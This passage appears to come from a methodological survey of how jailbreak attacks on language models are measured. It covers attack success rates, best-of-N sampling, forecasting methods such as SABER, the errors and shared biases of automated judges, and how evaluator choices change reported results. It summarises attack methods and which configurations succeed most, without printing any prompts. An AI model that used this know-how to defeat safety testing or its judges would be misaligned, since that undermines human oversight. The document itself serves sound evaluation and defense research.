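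All these figures depend on the number of independent attempts, which teams can easily overcount. If 300 prompts come from 12 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 88 independent prompts, and the bound rises to roughly 3.4 percent. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a worse case from their own experiment. One of their attacks sent the same prompt 100 times to a model whose settings left almost no randomness in its answers, so the 100 attempts were effectively one. They reran everything with random sampling switched on and now recommend counting the distinct responses to each goal, although a defense that always returns the same refusal will also produce identical text.

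### Attacks outside the sample

The bound applies only to attacks like those the team sampled. Kaur explains this with two distributions of prompts, Q for the test and P for actual use. A test that finds no successful attack limits the average rate of harm under Q but not under P, because the prompts that cause harm could be very rare in Q and very common in P. Any conclusion about P requires a further assumption linking the two distributions.

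For example, Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE, a defense that makes a model assess each request before answering it, on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 goals with an attack that randomly altered the characters in a prompt, and all 10,000 failed. If the attempts were independent draws, those failures would put the success rate below 0.03 percent. A different attack, which recast each request in another form, achieved 22 of the 100 goals with the same number of attempts. It achieved 8 under a stricter standard that required specific, usable help.

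Confidence intervals don't account for the possibility that future prompts will differ from the benchmark. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give an interval from about 42 to 58 percent, but they add that the real uncertainty is probably much larger for this reason. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 messages from real users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages. Those messages were mostly ordinary use, however, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, which would be needed to check this.

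The value of a failed attack as evidence also depends on how well the attack separates weak defenses from strong ones. Suppose an expert's campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. By Kaur's formula, one failed campaign favors the acceptable model by 9 to 1, about as much as 4,400 prompts without a failure from a benchmark on which the unsafe model fails 0.1 percent of the time. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns favor the acceptable model by less than 8 to 1. A team can estimate the 90 percent figure by running the campaign on a model known to have the weakness. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them.

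### What an average over prompts conceals

Suppose the 300 attempts were three attempts at each of 100 goals, and that attacks succeed 10 percent of the time on one goal and never on the other 99. The average success rate would be 0.1 percent, well within the bound, and the team would have a 73 percent chance of seeing no successes. But an attacker who wanted that one goal would have a 96 percent chance of achieving it within 30 attempts.

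An average can also make the weaker defense look stronger. On Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues found that SAGE stopped 99.8 percent of individual attempts while a separate classifier stopped 95.6 percent. After 100 attempts per goal, attacks had succeeded on 12 of the 100 goals against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. If every goal were equally vulnerable, attacks would have succeeded on about 18 goals against SAGE and about 99 against the classifier. The classifier's failures must therefore have been concentrated on a few goals, each of which counts only once however many attempts succeed.

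Testing one response per prompt hides this pattern completely. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual practice of checking only the model's most likely response with drawing many responses during an attack. Repeated sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of compute, and it changed the order of some models in a safety ranking.

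### Predicting many attempts from a few

A team that can afford 100 attempts per goal may want to know what 1,000 would achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER for this. It assumes that each goal has its own fixed chance of success, that attempts at a goal are independent, and that the chances across goals follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The method has three steps:

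1. Make n attempts at each goal and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most probable.
3. Predict the ASR after N attempts from the ASR after n attempts:

predicted ASR(N) = 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n ÷ N)^α

For example, suppose attacks have achieved 60 percent of goals after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, the predicted share of goals not yet achieved shrinks from 40 percent to 0.40 × 0.1^0.4, or about 16 percent, so the predicted ASR is 84 percent. A smaller α means more goals have success rates near zero and the ASR climbs more slowly.

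Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 goals with every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per goal to establish the true ASR, then predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts from samples of 100 attempts per goal. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each goal's observed success rate into the best-of-N formula, was off by 12.04 points. The simpler method predicts that an attack with no success on a goal in 100 attempts will never succeed on it.

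SABER's largest error was about 6 points, when it predicted 82.5 percent and the true figure was 88.6. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a developer. The Beta assumption passed the researchers' statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, unusually many goals seemed to have success rates near 0 or 1. The basic model also implies that attacks eventually succeed on every goal, though Feng and colleagues describe an extension for goals where they never do. SABER is fitted to the judge's verdicts, so the judge's mistakes carry over into its forecasts.

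Earlier forecasts erred in the same direction. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) extended a fitted curve to larger numbers of attempts and consistently underestimated the attack success rate for the most vulnerable models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used at most 1,000 test prompts to predict the success rate of the most dangerous prompt among tens of thousands. Its better method was within a factor of ten of the actual rate in 72 percent of cases.

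SABER's formula has a fixed exponent, α, but in *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) the exponent kept rising with the number of attempts. If this is general, SABER will tend to predict too few successes when there are many attempts. Biroli tested two small Qwen models, altering each prompt in 100 ways and drawing 300 responses to each version. He then fitted a five-parameter model to the results and used it to predict the outcome of trying up to 10,000 altered versions with one response each. Its estimates of the share of prompts on which every attempt would fail were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for SABER's Beta distribution. The attacks added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which users of a commercial service cannot do, but a check with altered characters showed the same structure.

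None of this helps a team that has seen no successes. The most probable Beta distribution then puts every goal's success rate at zero, so SABER predicts an ASR of zero for any number of attempts, and the team has to rely on the rule of three instead.

### How a correction can hide a working attack

The corrections for multiple testing in the previous section reduce false reports that a defense fails, but they also make real failures easier to miss. Suppose a team tries 1,000 transformations 20 times each. Useless transformations pass the judge 1 percent of the time, and one transformation works 20 percent of the time. An uncorrected test at the 5 percent level requires at least two successes in 20 and misses the real attack about 7 percent of the time. Bonferroni's correction lowers the level to 0.005 percent, which requires at least four successes and raises the chance of a miss to about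 41 percent.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. A false alarm caught during testing may require only a second look. If nobody catches it, the developer may delay a useful product or tighten a filter until it blocks harmless requests. A missed attack remains available to anyone who finds it later, and if it gives someone help with a biological weapon, for example, the harm could be far greater than that of any delay.

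Kaur calculates the sample size this judgment requires. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. The evidence must then favor safety by 100 to 1 before release. If an unsafe model fails on 1 percent of prompts and a safe one on 0.5 percent, meeting that standard takes 915 prompts with no failures. If the rates are 0.01 and 0.005 percent, it takes 92,097.

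Defenders of strict correction can reply that a team does not have to accept a 41 percent chance of a miss, because it can screen without a correction and then retest the candidates, as the previous section described. In the example, about 17 useless transformations would pass the screen. If the team gives every candidate 50 new attempts and requires at least four successes, the results are as follows:

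| Procedure | Successes required | Chance of missing the real attack | Expected false alarms | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 2 of 20 | 7% | 17 | 20,000 |
| Bonferroni | 4 of 20 | 41% | 0.04 | 20,000 |
| Screen, then retest | 2 of 20, then 4 of 50 | 7% | 0.03 | about 20,900 |

The second stage adds less than 5 percent to the number of attempts and recovers almost all the power lost to Bonferroni's correction. It cannot detect an attack that failed the screen, and a transformation that works 5 percent of the time has a 74 percent chance of failing it by succeeding fewer than two times in 20 attempts. A team worried about such attacks could retest every transformation that succeeded even once, which would take about 9,000 additional attempts.

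### Claims about some attack and claims about every attack

Suppose a team tests ten attacks, tolerates a success rate of up to 1 percent for each, and claims that at least one attack exceeds that rate. A single false rejection among the ten tests would be enough to produce that claim, so the team has to correct for all ten. Statisticians call this a union-intersection test, and *Familial inference* (2022) credits the idea to Roy in 1953.

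To claim the opposite, that every attack on the list stays below the limit, the developer must reject ten null hypotheses, each that one attack succeeds at least 1 percent of the time. If even one attack does succeed that often, the developer can make the false claim only when that attack's test wrongly rejects its null hypothesis, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. The other nine results cannot raise this risk, so each test can use the full 5 percent level. This design is called an intersection-union test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) proves both rules for experiments on online products, where a company may want a change to improve at least one measure while harming none.

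There is some disagreement about whether a corrected joint test supports conclusions about particular attacks. According to *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024), it supports only the conclusion that at least one attack exceeds the limit, and a conclusion about a particular attack should rest on that attack's own uncorrected test. This is reasonable if the team would have reported the attack whatever the result, but much less convincing if the team reported it because it did best out of ten.

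Testing every attack at the full significance level reduces the power to show that a defense holds against all of them. If each of ten independent tests has 90 percent power, the defense passes all ten only 35 percent of the time. The loss can be far larger when a single successful attempt fails the test. To show that an attack succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, a team then needs 299 attempts without a success. If all ten attacks really succeed 0.1 percent of the time, a tenth of the limit, the defense passes each test 74 percent of the time but passes all ten only 5 percent of the time.

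More data solves this problem. With 773 attempts per attack, the team can allow up to three successes and still reject a success rate of 1 percent at the 5 percent level. The same defense would then pass all ten tests about 92 percent of the time. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions a remedy that needs no extra data, raising the significance level of each test, but here that would make it easier to certify a defense that exceeds the limit. Even a large test provides no evidence about an eleventh attack that the team did not try.

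### Testing that a difference is small

Developers also claim that a new defense is as strong as the old one, or that it has no drawbacks because the model still answers harmless requests. A statistically nonsignificant difference cannot support either claim, so *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends an equivalence test.

This kind of test reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as a stated margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against plus the margin and the other against minus the margin. Rejecting both at the 5 percent level is equivalent to finding that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between those two values. If a difference would be harmful in only one direction, the team can run a single one-sided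 test, called a non-inferiority test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends a stricter level of 2.5 percent for that test and says researchers should fix the margin before they see the data.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new filter refuses at most 2 percentage points more harmless requests than the old one. If both filters handle the same requests, the number needed for 80 percent power at the 5 percent level is approximately:

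n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d ÷ m²

Here m is the margin and d is the share of requests on which the filters disagree. The calculation assumes neither filter is really worse. With 10 percent disagreement, the developer needs about 1,550 requests. With a margin of 1 point, the developer would need about 6,200.

The disagreement matters because opposite changes cancel out in an average. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, studied claims that shrinking a model preserves its performance. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the original and compressed models had exactly the same accuracy, they got different questions right. Two defenses with the same attack success rate could likewise fail on different goals. Singh also audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

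Equivalence testing can be done on a large scale. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores change when software breaks a task into steps or divides it among several copies of a model. It used 60,112 evaluations of six models and a preregistered margin of 2 points either way. Two of the three arrangements lowered the average score by 0.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant but within the margin Gringras had set for a difference that would matter. The third arrangement lowered the average by 7.3 points, and its effects varied widely. On one benchmark, which measures whether models flatter users, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. A developer who wants to claim equivalence for a particular model therefore has to test that model.

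The margin is harder to choose for attacks than for harmless requests because attackers can retry, which can turn a small difference in the success rate per attempt into a large one. Suppose the old defense fails on 0.1 percent of attempts and the new one on 1.1 percent. An attacker with 100 attempts at a goal then succeeds about 10 percent of the time against the old defense and 67 percent against the new one. The margin should therefore apply to the success rate after as many attempts as the threat model allows.

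A team that did not set an equivalence margin in advance can report the smallest one its data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what models can report about their own workings. If a new filter raises the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7 points, the smallest supported margin at the 5 percent level is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.7, or about 1.7 points. Readers can then decide whether an increase of that size is acceptable. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops the theory for margins chosen after seeing the data, using e-values, which are measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

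## Human checks of automated judges

The damage from judge errors depends on how often judges err in real red-team tests, which people can find out only by reading the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, collected 6,642 human labels. The study sent 100 harmful requests, drawn at random from the standard benchmark HarmBench, to four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. It used five attacks. The simplest repeated the plain request, and a best-of-N attack tried up to 10,000 versions with random character changes. In the third, another model rewrote the request. The other two searched for text to append to the request, one of them using a judge's scores as a guide.

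An automated judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people labeled only those it flagged as successful attacks. The researchers labeled 2,370 themselves, and workers on a labeling platform labeled the other 4,272. They graded each response from 1 to 5 and counted a 3 or higher as harmful. The grades measured whether the model complied, so even malware that would not run could count as harmful.

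Despite this lenient standard, only 1,437 of the flagged responses, or 22 percent, were harmful. The paper's text appears to swap the shares, giving 78 percent as harmful and 22 percent as harmless. The paper also notes that the number of responses falls as the grade rises. If so, the top three of the five grades cannot hold more than 60 percent of the total.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50 percent. Average accuracy was 57 percent according to the text and 53 percent according to a figure caption. Accuracy also varied with the model under attack. On plain requests, the judge supplied with HarmBench was right 45 percent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent for Gemma-27B. A different cut-off would not have helped much. One judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B above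 a random harmless one 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack.

These figures describe judges only on the responses that StrongREJECT flagged. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 500 of 10,000 responses, and another judge is right on half of those 500 and on 99 percent of the rest, which are mostly plain refusals. That judge is about 97 percent accurate overall but at chance on the flagged responses. Accuracy on the flagged responses matters more for an ASR, because those are the ones that count as successes. The human readers also could not find harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, since they read only the flagged ones.

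### Why two studies disagree about repeated sampling

A judge's precision is the share of the responses it flags that are really harmful, and researchers use it to correct an ASR. In the comparison from *A Coin Flip for Safety* mentioned earlier, multiplying each attack's ASR by the judge's precision for that attack moved best-of-N from first place to last.

Multiplying by precision is right if each achieved goal has one flagged response, as happens when a search stops at the first. If the search continues, a goal may collect several flagged responses, and only one of them has to be real. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) gives the general formula, where K is the number of flagged responses for a goal:

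precision-corrected ASR = average over all goals of 1 − (1 − precision)^K

In that paper, the correction cut the ASR most on the more robust of the models tested. The table shows how much K matters for a hypothetical attack with an uncorrected ASR of 90 percent.

| Flagged responses per achieved goal | Corrected ASR, precision 22% | Corrected ASR, precision 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 49% |
| 3 | 47% | 81% |
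| 10 | 82% | 90% |

Beyer and colleagues applied this kind of correction in their study of repeated sampling. Two people graded 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. The judge's precision was 59 percent when the attack produced a single response and 54 percent for goals where it had flagged only one of many responses, the cases most likely to be errors. Repeated sampling still raised the ASR after correction. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the corrected ASR was 25 percent with one response per goal and 62 percent with 50, down only slightly from 65 percent before correction.

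The corrected table does not quite match the stated method. Multiplying the single-response rates by 59 percent should turn 32 percent into 19, but the table has 25, which implies a precision of about 79 percent. The conclusion does not depend on this discrepancy. Even if every goal achieved with 50 responses had only one flagged response, so that the 50-response ASR had to be multiplied by 54 percent, it would still be higher than the single-response ASR times 59 percent in all 20 combinations of attack and model. This assumes that precision is similar across the combinations, which the researchers pooled.

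Three researchers worked on both papers. The difference is more likely to come from the attacks than from the screening judge or the choice of models, because both papers used StrongREJECT with the same cut-off and both attacked Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Beyer and colleagues ran a best-of-N attack but left it out of the corrected table, and that is the attack whose ranking collapsed in the other paper. It also had up to 10,000 attempts to find a response that would fool the judge, compared with 50.

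The number of flagged responses matters most. Beyer and colleagues found that most successful runs had several. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several per goal, although its headline correction does not count any beyond the first. The two results are compatible because one flagged response from a long search is poor evidence of a real success, while many are better evidence, provided that the judge's mistakes are not all on the same goals.

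### Error rates on less selected responses

Judges do much better on responses that another judge hasn't already filtered. In September 2026, Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. One set has 400 responses, including refusals. The other has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals. People labeled 73 of those 330 as successful attacks. The counts below are for the second set and follow from Mu's published percentages.

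| Judge | Real successes flagged, of 73 | Failed attacks flagged, of 257 | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 3.9% | 87% |
| StrongREJECT | 65 | 15 | 6% | 81% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 12% | 65% |

JADES also did best on the first set, with a false positive rate of 5.8 percent. It splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answers, while JailbreakBench asks a model for one overall verdict. Mu ran both on the same underlying model, so their different methods probably explain most of the gap. JADES's developers created the first data set, which could have favored it, but a rival judge's developers created the second. Both sets are in English and fairly small.

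StrongREJECT's precision was 81 percent here and 22 percent in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Part of the gap may be due to software, since Mu used a version with written scoring criteria and the earlier study used a fine-tuned model. But the same judge could produce both figures if the share of real successes differed. In Mu's second set, 22 percent of responses were real successes. If only 1 percent had been, as in a long search against a strong defense, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 13 percent. A team therefore cannot apply the precision from a published validation to its own test.

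Even the lowest of these error rates, 3.9 percent, is too high for unchecked best-of-N scoring. If the judge's errors were independent, it would record at least one false success on 98 percent of goals after scoring 100 harmless responses per goal that were not refusals.

### Goals on which nearly every flag is false

Precision correction works badly when a judge's precision varies from goal to goal. In the best-of-N study described earlier, Biroli collected 10,000 responses from a small Qwen model to each of 400 requests. Two judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, scored all 4 million responses. Biroli then labeled 500 responses in a blind check, set aside 37 as unclear, and counted even partial or degraded harmful content as harmful.

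| Rule for flagging a response | Responses flagged | Precision | Share of harmful responses caught | Goals achieved, of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite flags it | 174,144 | 14% | 85% | 400 |
| HarmBench flags it | 11,210 | 79% | 30% | 395 |
| Both flag it | 5,092 | 88% | 15% | 361 |

The fourth column covers only the harmful responses that at least one judge flagged. Choosing a different rule changes the number of flagged responses 34-fold but lowers the ASR only from 100 to 90 percent, because 10,000 attempts provide many chances for a success even under a strict rule.

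On the 20 hardest goals, Biroli labeled 97 of the responses that only Granite had flagged and found 2 harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4 percent of responses to these goals, or about 140 per goal. The correction formula fails here. With 140 flagged responses per goal and Granite's average precision of 14 percent, the formula makes a real success virtually certain on every one of the 20 goals. With the 2 percent precision found on these goals, it still gives each goal a 94 percent chance of a real success, because it spreads the few harmful responses evenly across the goals, although both of the ones Biroli found could have come from a single goal.

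*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal. This helps only if people read some of them, because when the judge reliably mislabels responses to a goal, most further flags repeat the same mistake.

### Asking the same judge again

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested whether successes hold up under repetition. They started from a familiar problem: a jailbreak prompt with a high published ASR works on only 5 of 10 attempts. They then applied their rule of unanimous repeated verdicts to four attacks on five open models, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row. This lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. One attack's ASR fell from 96 to 80 percent.

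The decline came from the judge's randomness. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, which should make it give a response the same verdict every time, ten verdicts produced exactly the same ASR as one. If each repetition had drawn a new response from the attacked model, that model's randomness should still have lowered the ASR somewhat. The experiment therefore seems to measure how consistently a judge scores the same response, and it leaves open how reliably a prompt works when someone sends it again.

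It also cannot show which successes were false, because nobody labeled the responses. Requiring ten verdicts of "harmful" in a row also removes real successes. If a judge recognizes a harmful response 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, that response has only a 60 percent chance of passing all ten. This may explain why one attack's ASR under the ten-verdict rule fell from 86 to 32 percent when the judge's temperature rose from zero to one. Taking the majority of ten verdicts would reduce random errors in both directions. It would not reduce errors the judge makes consistently, and at temperature zero all of its errors are consistent.

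The paper also gives two sizes for its test set, 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. With five runs of each prompt, an ASR of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 11 points for 10 prompts and 1 point for 1,000.

### Why agreement between judges does not establish correctness

A second judge helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first judge's. Biroli's labels allow a rough test of this on real jailbreak attempts. Based on those labels, Granite wrongly flags an estimated 3.9 percent of harmless responses and the HarmBench classifier 0.06 percent. If these errors were independent, both judges would have wrongly flagged about 90 of the 4 million responses, but the labels suggest about 640, seven times as many. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on 12 harmless responses among the 96 labeled responses that both judges had flagged.

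*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a similar excess of shared errors among much stronger judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a safety data set, their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, slightly less than the 71 percent they averaged individually. These were preference judgments, so the figures may not apply exactly to judging jailbreaks.

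In that study, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as among three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more correlation between models from the same developer, but also between models that were individually accurate. Better judges may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, mixing strong judges with weaker open models gave more independent evidence, though on one data set the three strongest judges alone were still more accurate.

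Judges can also agree because they share a standard that differs from the one people use. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. The paper's possible explanations include overly literal reading, conventions missing from the scoring instructions, and a shared reluctance to award top marks, but the data could not separate them.

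Attack searches make the problem worse, because they select responses that judges tend to flag. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some goals but were consistently wrong by the human labels. When every other judge was wrong about a response, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17 percent. If the judges' errors were independent, it would have stayed near its usual level. The human labelers may have been wrong in some of these cases, since a wrong label makes every correct judge look wrong at once.

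A panel can still help decide which responses people should read first. In Biroli's test, a response that both judges flagged was about six times as likely to be harmful as one that Granite flagged, whether or not the other judge agreed. Using agreement as the final verdict is riskier, because it discarded 85 percent of the harmful responses that at least one judge had flagged.

### Rules for confirming flagged responses

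Human confirmation directly addresses errors that judges share, and it takes less work than labeling every response. To support an attack success rate (ASR), a team needs one confirmed success per goal. It can keep every flagged response, shuffle them within each goal, and have someone read them until one proves harmful. At a precision of 22 percent, that person has to read between four and five responses on average. For a goal with that typical precision, the chance that the first 13 are all harmless is below 5 percent.

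Hard goals need far more reading. At the 2 percent precision that Biroli found, a reader would have to read about 150 responses for a 95 percent chance of finding a harmful one. A team should therefore set a maximum number of responses per goal before reading starts, and report goals that reach it without a confirmed success as unresolved. Counting them all as failed attacks would understate the ASR, and counting them all as successes would reintroduce the judge's errors. If 60 of 100 goals have a confirmed success and 15 are unresolved, the team would report an ASR between 60 and 75 percent.

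Human readers also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 assignments by outside labelers and agreed with 95 percent of the labels. The second reader recommended earlier should therefore check each confirmed success, without knowing the first verdict or which defense was under test. This adds little work because the second reader sees only confirmed successes.

Teams that cannot read responses for every goal can estimate precision from a random sample and correct the ASR, but they should do this separately for each attack-model pair. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has at least 105 labels for each pair. With 105 labels and a precision of 22 percent, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

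Readers should also see a random sample of responses that the judge did not flag. Biroli labeled 96 that neither judge had flagged and found 3 harmful. Scaled up to all 3.8 million unflagged responses, that would be about 119,000 missed harmful responses, four times the estimated number that the judges caught. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, but even at the low end of the 95 percent interval, the judges missed more harmful responses than they caught. On these estimates, about 3.7 percent of all responses were harmful, close to the 4.4 percent that Granite flagged, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Correcting for precision alone would have given a much worse estimate of 0.6 percent.

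## Experiments rerun with different analytic choices

Two careful teams could test the same defense and report very different success rates, even with a perfect judge. Each team must choose which requests to send, how many times to send them and which model settings to use, and each choice has several defensible options. Researchers have measured the effect of these choices by rerunning or rescoring experiments with some of them changed.

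### The choices open to an evaluator

| Choice | Favors a claim that the attack works | Favors a claim that the defense holds |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompts | Mild or ambiguous requests that a model may reasonably answer | Blatant requests that models have learned to refuse |
| Subset of a benchmark | Requests on which attacks worked in a trial run | Requests on which they failed |
| Transformations kept | Only the most effective | All of them, averaged |
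| Attempts per goal | Many | One |
| Combining attempts | One success in N is enough | Each attempt counts separately, or most must succeed |
| Temperature | High, if one success in N is enough | Zero |
| System prompt | Usually none | Usually one with safety instructions |
| Response length | Usually short | Usually long |
| Judge and its instructions | Counts any answer that is not a refusal | Requires specific, usable help |
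| Exclusions | Drop attacks that crashed or never finished | Drop garbled or ambiguous successes |
| Model version | An older model, or one without its filters | The newest model with every safeguard on |
| Stopping point | Continue until the attack succeeds | Stop after a small, fixed number of attempts |

With only two options for each of these 12 choices, there are 4,096 ways to run and score one test. A threat model rules out many of them. For example, if the attacker is a member of the public using a chat application, the tester should leave the developer's filters on and keep the application's temperature setting.

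Some of these choices can raise the attack success rate (ASR) in one experiment and lower it in another. HarmBench found that the ASR fell as models wrote longer responses, so short responses usually favor the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge causes this drop, since extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful response harmless. But a judge that requires detailed help might count an attack as failed because the tester cut the response short.

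### One response against 392

The number of attempts can decide which attack looks stronger. The researchers who devised Generation Exploitation, which samples responses under many model settings, reported an attack success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported 0.31 for GCG, a well-known attack that searches for text to append to a request, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

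Chouldechova and colleagues traced how the original researchers produced each figure. For GCG, the researchers refined the appended text over 500 steps, then generated one response to the final version of each request. For their own attack, they generated 392 responses per request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. Letting the judge choose among the responses instead made only a modest difference, so the 0.89 is in effect a best-of-392 score.

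A fairer comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 prompts from its 500 steps worked. Chouldechova and colleagues did not run this comparison, but their other results suggest the ranking could reverse if each attack had one response per goal. In their rerun of Generation Exploitation, a single response succeeded about 20 percent of the time under most settings, less than GCG's 31 percent. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

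One possible defense of the original comparison is that GCG uses far more computing power for each response it tests. In their review of safety evaluations, Beyer and colleagues estimate that GCG with default settings runs the attacked model forward about 256,000 times per goal. Generating 392 responses of 500 tokens (word fragments) each would take 196,000 runs. The comparison is less lopsided if the threat model limits computing power rather than the number of responses.

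In their second rerun, Chouldechova and colleagues revisited a published study of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. That study made about 50 attempts per goal with each method but sent each unaltered request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the strongest method had an attack success rate of 0.88, compared with 0.31 for the unaltered requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, the rate was 0.83. Most of the other methods had scored below 0.6, so repeating the unaltered requests did better than most of the jailbreaks on this model.

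With 160 goals, the margin of error on 0.83 is about 6 points, which is larger than the difference between 0.83 and 0.88. But the rerun used a different judge from the original study. It also used a temperature of 2.0, the highest the researchers tried, which can produce garbled text that a judge may wrongly count as a success. In the experiment described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, where 100 repetitions raised the ASR from zero to between 50 and 100 percent, depending on the judge.

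Nguyen and colleagues also changed the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna. An attack that hides the request in nested fiction achieved 32 percent of goals with one response per goal. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request achieved 64 percent with up to 25 responses. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses per goal, the fiction attack's success rate rose to 66 percent and the rewriting attack's fell to 16 percent.

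Both gaps exceed three standard errors, so sampling error in the 50 requests is unlikely to explain them. But Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, because they ran each version only once. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which may have weakened it more than the smaller number of responses did.

### Which versions of an attack to count

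Many attacks have adjustable settings, so a tester must also decide which versions to report. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 versions of an attack that teaches the model a letter-substitution code and then sends the request in that code. The versions differed in how many letters the code left unchanged and how many worked examples the model saw. Against Mistral-7B, the best version achieved 81 of 100 goals and the average version achieved 16. For every goal, at least one version succeeded.

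Maple and colleagues recommend publishing all three numbers, along with a measure of how far the best version stands above the average:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

The value here is 0.80, whereas a value near zero would mean that all versions performed about equally well. The 100 percent figure is a best-of-36 score, so it is as vulnerable to judge errors as any other best-of-N score.

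Even these summaries depend on which versions the tester includes. By the paper's definition, the code in six versions, including the best one, leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request is not encoded. Without those six, the best ASR falls from 81 to 28 percent and the average from 16 to 6 percent. A tester could reasonably keep them as one end of the attack's range or drop them because they encode nothing.

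Results for a second attack in the same study varied less. In this attack, another model refines the request over several rounds, using one of three sets of instructions. Across nine versions tested against Mistral-7B, the highest attack success rate was 69 percent and the average was 40 percent. With three rounds, at least one of the three sets of instructions succeeded for 88 percent of goals.

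### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues propose a two-part test for whether an ASR comparison means anything. The tester first writes down what each ASR is supposed to estimate, which requires four things:

- the exact definition of a successful attack;
- the population of goals the test is meant to represent;
- the attacker's knowledge, resources and method;
- the rule for combining attempts.

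Together these define a true probability of success for each attack or system. The first part of the test, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, is whether the conclusion would follow if the tester knew both probabilities exactly. The comparison of 0.89 with 0.31 is weak on this point, because even the exact best-of-392 and single-response probabilities would not show which attack is better for someone with a fixed number of attempts.

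The second part, measurement validity, requires each ASR to accurately measure the probability it is meant to estimate. The requests must represent the intended population, and the judge must closely match the stated definition of success. A comparison that satisfies both parts is meaningful. Identical procedures do not guarantee this, as the earlier example of two equally safe systems with different scores showed, and they are not always necessary. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada would need different procedures in English and French but the same definition of toxic speech.

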